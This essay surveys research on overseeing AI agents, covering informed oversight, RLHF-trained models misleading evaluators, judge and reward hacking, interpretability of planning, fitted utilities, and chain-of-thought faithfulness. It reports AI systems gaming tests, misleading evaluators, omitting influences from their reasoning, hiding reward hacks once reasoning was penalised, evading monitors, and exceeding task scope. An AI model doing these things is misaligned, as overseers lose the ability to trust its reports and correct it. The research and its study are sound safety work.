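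Knowing less is the more serious problem. In this invented example, an agent chooses between two paints for the car.

| | Paint A | Paint B |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | A glossy pink car by noon | A duller pink car by evening |
| What the agent has read about the paint | Its fumes corrode brake lines | It is harmless |
| The overseer's rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The rating if the overseer knew what the agent knows | 0 | 0.8 |

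If people train the agent on these ratings, it will learn to use paint A even if it doesn't want to damage the brakes or deceive anyone.

Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016, and Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes it as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. The overseer's ratings have to be accurate enough that the agent can't use its own knowledge to predict where they will be wrong. This is difficult even if the overseer is smarter than the agent. For example, a student who copies an essay from an obscure book knows its source, but a much cleverer teacher might have to search a whole library to find it.

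Occasional thorough inspections would help if they could find the flaw. Suppose inspectors discover the corroded brakes in a fraction p of cases and give a rating of −10 when they do. The expected rating for paint A is then 0.9 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, which is lower than paint B's once p is above about 0.9%. Christiano's imagined burrito judge, which examined a random 1% of burritos, could work this way. But if the inspectors can't recognize the flaw however long they look, p is 0 and the penalty is never applied, whatever its size.

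*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described a case where more observation doesn't help. An AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that protects a diamond. A trained network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for the actions with the best predicted judgment.

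Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve it because the predicted video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the network probably has to represent the tampering. If people could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

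Christiano and colleagues considered adding a "reporter" to the network that would answer questions using the network's internal calculations. Developers would train it on simple cases where people knew the right answers. This might produce a direct translator, which puts the information in the network's calculations into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. After a theft that nobody can see, the human simulator would report that the diamond was safe. Both give the same answers in every simple case, so the training can't distinguish them. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistakes.

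Of the four requirements, an approval-directed agent clearly doesn't need a written goal. Arthur computes a score for each action, but a network that learned from Hugh's ratings might choose well without computing one. Either way, nobody has to read any scores. But the overseer has to find out what the agent expects to happen, in terms a person understands, and that account has to match the knowledge the agent acts on. So at least the agent's predictions still have to be readable and faithful. In the pink-car calculation, only the predictions revealed the danger.

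Byrnes adds that an AI inventing new technology might consider plans in terms that no human has heard of, and a learned imitation of its overseer wouldn't be able to rate them. The overseer would then need to learn new ideas as well as new facts.

### Training on human judgments

RLHF put much of this into practice, but its raters are reward models or real people with limited time, and the finished network doesn't necessarily choose actions by predicting approval. Christiano had warned that developers who searched for capable agents while treating their insides as a black box might find one that earned high approval in every test but pursued something else elsewhere. He thought developers were unlikely to build AI that way, but training a large network by reinforcement learning comes fairly close.

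In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's outputs. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With a reward model based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

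The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. Nobody had intended to train the models to mislead. Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but developers use quick judgments because careful ones cost too much.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested a method much closer to Christiano's. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the reward for their next action. That reward included an overseer's opinion of how useful the action would be later, but did not depend on what actually happened later. The agents could learn a long plan only if the overseer thought each step was a good idea.

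In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any program would pass. Training with MONA prevented this cheating without the researchers having to detect it, and the model wrote better programs even though it appeared to do worse on its own tests.

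MONA doesn't help when the overseer approves a single action by mistake. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its next step, so it would learn to choose paint A. The agent also won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate, as Christiano had expected of Arthur. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

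A more capable overseer makes fewer mistakes, but may still make enough for an agent to exploit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, used language models to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and a smaller model earned rewards for solutions they accepted. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters over 150 training steps.

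| Judge | Size compared with the model | Answers the judge accepted | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 3 times | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 3 times | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6 times | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16 times | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Rewarding this model for correct answers didn't measurably improve it either, so the judges can't be the only reason it didn't improve. But the same training raised the accuracy of a model three times as large by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the judges produced a clear improvement.

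Some of the mistakes were easy to find. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model explained each step correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge accepted it despite having all the information it needed to catch the error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same pattern when AI agents do safety research, because optimization will leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

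People also miss dangerous actions that no one has optimized to fool them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of its coding agent with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

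An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began using it by default in place of most requests for permission. Like the pseudo-genie, the system consults a person only occasionally, for example after the classifier blocks three actions in a row. But the classifier flags destructive or irreversible actions rather than predicting what the user would click. A pseudo-genie that predicted these testers perfectly would have approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. Arthur might have refused more, since he would have asked what the testers would say after considering each command at length.

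## Whether trained networks compute anything like expected utility

Christiano's overseer has to know what an agent expects to happen. MIRI's shutdown designs also needed a score that the agent computes and acts on. Nobody writes expectations or a score into a neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the network computes.

People who disagree about whether trained networks compute anything like expected utility often rely on different kinds of evidence. A network's choices may fit a utility function, as the hospital administrator's budget fitted a price per life. A network may plan, meaning that it represents later actions in advance and these representations affect what it does now. Or it may compute a score for each option and choose an option because of its score. Only this last kind of score is what the early proposals were meant to inspect, and neither a good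 fit nor evidence of planning shows that a network computes one.

### Programs with explicit scores

Some trained systems do have explicit scores. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that Leela's network has two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output predicts the result of the game. A search program written by people uses both to try out sequences of moves, concentrating on those that the policy favors or that lead to positions with high values. It then plays the move it has tried most often.

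The value the system gives a chess position is an expected utility in the strict sense. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a position with a 60% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 10% of a loss is worth 0.5. An overseer can read this number, the moves the search tried, and how often it tried each one. People also wrote the goal, since the rules of chess define a win.

But the 0.5 comes from a network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. The display doesn't show why the position is worth 0.5 rather than 0.2, so the overseer can read the score but not check it.

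### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's network plays well even without the search program. It has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network relies on rules of thumb about the current position or works out later moves internally.

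They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. The network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change the numbers for one square at a time. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the numbers for a single square, and pasted them into a run on the original position.

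The square where the player's second move would land mattered far more than most others. When the researchers replaced its numbers in one of the middle layers, the odds of the right first move fell, on average, by enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. They also found a component that passes information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, lowered the odds enough to turn a 50% probability into 18% or less. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, and it predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

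The researchers could therefore read a later move, and interfering with it changed the first move. They did not read a value or test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does compare them, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

Even an overseer who could read this look-ahead could not reliably predict the network's move from it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer got right but the final output got wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers tended to replace the winning move, usually part of a sacrifice, with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted the network's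 internal numbers so that the opponent's threats influenced its choice less, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

The network's own value output favored the right move in 97.0% of them. Getting those values requires running the network separately on the position after each move, which the search program does but a single pass does not. A network can therefore be able to produce a correct, readable score and still choose its move without using it.

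### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a search, so perhaps it isn't surprising that it looks ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had neither a search program nor an explicit model of its world. It was trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

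Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would keep track of the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Their probes could read both. Across the grid, the readings formed connected paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The paths became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before acting.

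To test whether the network used these paths, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the network's internal numbers so that it represented the player as never entering the squares on the short route, and as taking the first step of the long one. The player then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size produced this result only about 30% of the time. Changing the planned route of a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases.

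*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network has a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of how the network builds this plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the squares of the level. Many channels represent movement in a particular direction. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that the player will push a box on that square to the right.

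Some of the network's weights extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path form. If two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 channels that store paths, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37.

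The competition between paths is a kind of ranking, but the researchers did not show that a path's strength estimates how good its outcome would be. The network has a separate output for expected future reward, and it gets its next move from the path channels. The network loosely fits MIRI's description of a system that models, predicts and ranks, but it has no list of plans and scores that anyone could print out.

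It also took a lot of work to read. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand, in a game where they could list every possible move in advance, and still could not interpret 21 of them.

### Planning ahead in language models

For language models, much of the evidence about internal planning comes from how they write rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, identified words that could rhyme at the end of a line before it began writing the line, and that these words shaped the rest of the line. Changing the target words led the model to write an entirely different poem, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*.

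Studies of other models have disagreed about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) defines planning as both representing the rhyme in advance and choosing the words in between to lead up to it. The paper reports evidence of planning across 23 open models.

In the Qwen-3 models, however, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found little sign that the rhyme shaped the words before it. Steering the larger models toward a new rhyme changed the last word to match, but the words leading up to it did not suit the new rhyme any better. When a model received those words without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

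In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used a probe to detect the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and it was clearer in larger models. But interfering with that information had a real effect only in Google's Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word from the previous line and made almost no use of the information at the line break. A successful probe therefore shows that a network contains information, but doesn't establish that the network uses it.

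Even when a planned rhyme shapes a line, it is very different from a utility. An overseer who could read the candidate words would know how the line might end, but not what makes one ending better than another.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The strongest claim that language models have utilities is based on their choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used short descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 language models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first.

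They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their method assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. It gives 50% for no gap, and approaches 100% as the gap grows.

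Suppose a model chooses between a cure for a disease, $10,000 and a pet parrot. For simplicity, every variance in this invented example is 0.5, so the denominator is 1.

| Choice | How often the model takes the first option | Gap in utility that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cure or money | 84% | 1.0 |
| Money or parrot | 69% | 0.5 |

If the parrot has a utility of 0, the money has 0.5 and the cure has 1.5. These utilities predict that the model will choose the cure over the parrot 93% of the time. If it does, one set of utilities accounts for all three choices. If it usually chooses the parrot, its preferences run in a circle, like those in the pizza example, and no set of utilities will fit them well.

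Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with model size. The largest models had circular preferences over fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. More capable models also came closer to following the expected-utility formula. The utility they gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average of the utilities of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

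Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan appeared to count as much as about ten in the United States, and the model's own well-being appeared to count more than that of a middle-class American.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested what they called corrigibility. They added outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would later be reversed, and checked whether the model disfavored reversals of strong preferences more than reversals of weak ones. Larger models did so more consistently, but the researchers noted that this does not mean the models actively resist changes to their values. The test measured which descriptions a model picked, whereas the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues measured what models did.

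None of these fits required looking inside a model, but the researchers also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal numbers. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the fit. The researchers concluded that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". The probes suggest that the models represent something like a utility, but Ma and Rui's results show why researchers would also have to change that representation and check whether the models' choices change.

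### Sensitivity to context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has one set of utilities or several. They repeated the exercise with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task.

The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The least stable categories included human lives and the model's own survival. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI ranked above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It didn't rank above preventing a death in any region when the model was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task.

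Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities in the original study stayed stable across many changes of wording, including translation into seven languages and the addition of unrelated text. Their own results are compatible with this. In a related experiment on how models rank countries, rewording the question had a significant effect in 10% of their comparisons for one model, compared with 37% for changing the task.

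Exchange rates were especially unstable. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero, and for the typical pair the highest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this comes from the measure, because a ratio can swing wildly when the utility on the bottom is close to zero. But the original exchange rates are delicate too. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N:

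U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for two countries, a difference of 0.7 in b makes one life in the first country worth two in the second, and a difference of 2.3 makes it worth ten. A small change in the fitted utilities can therefore produce a large change in the number of lives.

The models' preferences themselves may not change with the task. A model writing a video script for someone may instead choose what it expects that person to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Under either one, an overseer can't assume that utilities measured during one task will hold during another.

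### Whether fitted utilities guide behavior

Preferences that are stable and coherent may still have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman had language models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The winner's sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

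The models could have done better. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models also didn't treat every imaginary prize as irrelevant. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no prize only 40.5% of the time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in games with shared consequences. Researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict play in the final round, where a player has no later rounds to consider. In every game, every model's choices earned it more than its stated preferences predicted.

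Zhou and Ackerman also cite contrary evidence from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match the donations they recommended and the requests they refused. The painting question also suggests a match, although naming a painting is much closer to answering a survey than writing an essay is. Overall, fitted utilities seem to predict a model's choices best when it is explicitly comparing options, and they poorly predict how hard it will work for an outcome.

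### Scores that influence choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (May 2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues reported something closer to an internal score that causes a choice. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included math problems, coding and fiction. They fitted a utility to each task and trained a probe to predict it from the model's internal numbers. For new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

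They also used the probe's direction to push those numbers up or down. When they raised one task and lowered the other in Gemma, it chose the raised task about 99% of the time. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. The same intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe's predictions were more accurate there.

The score depends on the character the model is playing. Normally it was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the order reversed. An overseer who read the scores while the model was acting as a helpful assistant could not assume they would stay the same when it played another character. In Qwen, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant was useless for a version of the model that further training had made sadistic.

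Gemma's score is only part of an expected-utility calculation. It rates a task described in the prompt, but the experiment does not show that the model predicts the task's consequences or weights them by probability. The same direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent a more general kind of approval. Artificially changing the score is enough to change a choice, but Gemma may not normally choose by comparing two scores.

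Expected reward is closer to the original formula. If a language model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward partway through a problem is the probability that it will get the answer right. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons, could be used to predict this probability about as well as the whole layer.

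They then silenced the top 1% of these neurons in four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while silencing random neurons left it at 74.6%. They tested one of the layers on other tasks, and silencing the neurons there barely affected the model's recall of facts. These results would make sense if the model used a forecast of its own success while reasoning. But Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, partly because these neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large values, and silencing those might harm performance regardless of what they represent.

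A network can also forecast success without comparing actions, just as a student can sense that an exam is going badly without using that feeling to choose an answer. But developers can build a comparison around such a forecast. Xu and colleagues used related neurons, which respond when the chance of success suddenly changes, to guide a search through possible reasoning steps. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a method that reads expected reward from a model's internal numbers during training, so developers don't have to run a second large network to estimate it. In both cases, the score affects what happens because a program outside the model reads it, much as Leela's search program reads the value output.

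### The training objective and the learned goal

If researchers found a score that drove a network's choices, they would still need to work out what it measured. They could not learn this from the reward function, because developers use it only to grade the network during training, and the finished network need not contain a copy of it.

Suppose the network that developers rewarded for pink cars came to value pink surfaces in general, and that it has a readable value output. It might score a plan to paint a wall pink at 0.98, although the reward function would give the finished wall 0. An overseer who assumed the score measured the same thing as the reward function would expect a pink car.

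Chess is an easier case, because the rules determine who has won and a search program can apply them exactly. Even so, Sandmann and colleagues measured a gap between what Leela's network was trained to do and what it learned. They took the puzzles in which the network had found the right move and then discarded it, and ran the search that produces its training targets. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so the targets would have been correct if these positions had come up in training.

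They probably never came up, and the network seems to have carried over a preference for safe play that usually worked. Its objective was correct, but an overseer who read that objective would have predicted the wrong move. This is a mild case, since a misplaced habit of caution is less serious than skillful pursuit of a goal other than winning.

Rewards can also encourage behavior their designers never mention. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra time to compute. They showed that training had encouraged this behavior.

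Developers train language models using text prediction and several kinds of reward, so there isn't even a single objective to read. Predicting the next word well does not require valuing a Japanese life above an American one, and probably no one set out to reward GPT-4o for doing so. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, and they suspect this is because the models share training text. If so, a developer could know every objective used in training and still not know which preferences the model had picked up from its data. To find out, developers have to test the model where different goals would lead to different behavior, or audit the network itself for objectives that are hidden in its behavior.

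## Whether written reasoning or readings of a network can replace the calculation

Auditing a network for a hidden objective is slow, and an overseer often has only minutes to judge an action. Under the early proposals, the overseer could have seen the agent's options, with the predicted outcome and score for each. Nobody can extract this information from a language model. But a model trained to reason writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, usually in ordinary language, and its developers can read it. They can also read the plan it proposes, ask how confident it is, and use probes to read some of the numbers inside the network.

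| In the explicit calculation | What an overseer can read now | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every option the agent scored | The options the model mentions | Options it never wrote down |
| A predicted outcome for each option | What the model writes about likely results | Consequences it has information about but leaves out |
| A probability for each outcome | The model's stated confidence | Evidence that this number affects its choice |
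| A utility for each outcome | Reasons in words, or a probe's reading | A score that is known to drive the choice |

In the pink-car calculation, only the predicted outcomes showed the danger, and a chain of thought could include those predictions. An agent that was going to build self-replicating machines might well mention them while planning, and any reader would understand. In 2015, MIRI worried that nobody could build a world model that people could search for carbon atoms, let alone read. Written reasoning solves much of that problem, but it also has to be faithful to the agent's actual reasoning.

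Stated confidence is less useful. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly, but this confidence is about success at the task. An honest agent would have been at least 98% confident in each of the three plans for the pink car.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test faithfulness by giving a model a hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as somebody's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

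*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rates a little before they leveled off. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

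Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The models' rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that gave someone's opinion 53.9% of the time.

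A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who reads only what an agent reports may therefore miss a lot of its reasoning.

These percentages depend on how researchers count and on the kind of influence. Young had earlier classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. That is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for harmful influences, but a leaked answer that earns a model more reward is a helpful hint, so the model may rarely acknowledge it.

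A chain of thought can also disclose a decision and still mislead its reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether models stay faithful to a source document, including documents that conflict with their training. On those documents, a Claude Sonnet model's most common failure, in 65.1% of cases, was to argue in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then depart from it. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and departed from its content without saying so. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. All three are older models. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instruction would find it responsible, because it would not show that the model had replaced the task with a different one.

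Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found leading models that would answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, with an argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to find more varied cases by running experiments on a model's ordinary behavior. In one case, the model's reasoning falsely attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show having been a big hit. In others, the reasoning gave no false explanation but omitted an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action by reading it.

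### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of calculations, so any summary in words has to omit most of them. A chain of thought that leaves out the hint might be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

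They tested three small models, and by the usual standard at least 80% of the chains influenced by a hint were unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same chains. One replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the model's answer changed, it had been using the chain. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. Another test altered a model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. In at least half of the chains they could test this way, Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer after it unlearned one of the steps.

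A chain of thought could also pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For instance, the model might write at length about considerations that favor the hinted answer, then follow its own argument to that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains of thought for each question. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata, or black squares marking the answer, writing more chains made little difference for any of the models.

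So a missing hint doesn't prove that the written reasoning is fake, but an incomplete account can be as dangerous as a false one for an overseer who has to approve a single action. An agent choosing between paints for the car might write several accurate paragraphs about gloss and drying times and leave out that one of the paints corrodes brake lines. Generating 16 more chains of reasoning might reveal the corrosion, but only if the agent sometimes mentions such things.

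### Reasoning that a model needs to write down

Hint experiments use influences that a model can easily absorb without writing anything. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks are different. The paper has more than 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their argument depends on the workings of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models.

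A transformer produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, passing information through a fixed series of layers for each one. A result from a late layer can't go back to an early layer unless the model writes a token that depends on that result and then reads it. If a task needs more steps in sequence than the layers can perform, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to think out loud, meaning that models often write down reasoning they could have done internally.

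METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than to a model's description of itself. Its experiments suggested that the scratchpad might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice.

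Building a self-replicating machine would take a great deal of planning, and an agent would probably have to do much of it in writing. That writing would also help drive the action. This is the best argument that written reasoning could replace the utility calculation for at least some purposes.

Korbak and colleagues describe limits to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The text that a model needs to write might look harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network, or it might stop being ordinary English. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a database with one command, also take very little reasoning, especially once people give agents more authority.

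Korbak and colleagues also list ways in which developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning on results does not specifically reward legible reasoning. Developers might reward or penalize the reasoning itself, and training on final answers could affect it indirectly, since the same weights produce both. New designs might let models reason at length in numbers that are never converted to text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it.

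*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to grade a model's written reasoning on legibility, which is whether a person could follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Legibility closely matches the requirement that an overseer can read the calculation. Coverage is weaker than faithfulness, because a text can contain a complete argument for an answer that the model reached in another way.

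Measurements from autumn 2026 are less reassuring. OpenAI tested whether models could change how they write their reasoning when instructed to, an ability it considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The test did not measure how often models do this unprompted. But in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks, Astra succeeded without writing any reasoning, so those attacks did not require it to think out loud.

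In other tests the reasoning was informative. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would attack simulated targets outside the scope of their task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In its reasoning, Astra often acknowledged the limits of the task before going beyond them, which an overseer would want to know. Attacks became much rarer when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits.

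Astra's reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was being tested. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo Research evaluated the model before its release and concluded that, because of this, low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon fits the necessity argument better. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the model's reasoning is readable by default, and that it can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks when it does.

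### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google's developers accidentally made one of the mistakes that Korbak and colleagues had warned about. In a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, they applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full account, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on Argon.

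The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task. Penalizing the work pushes a model to stop taking shortcuts, or at least to take less obvious ones. If the penalty also depends on the written reasoning, the model can reduce it by leaving the shortcuts out of its reasoning while still taking them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on how a model's reward hacking changed during training. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end.

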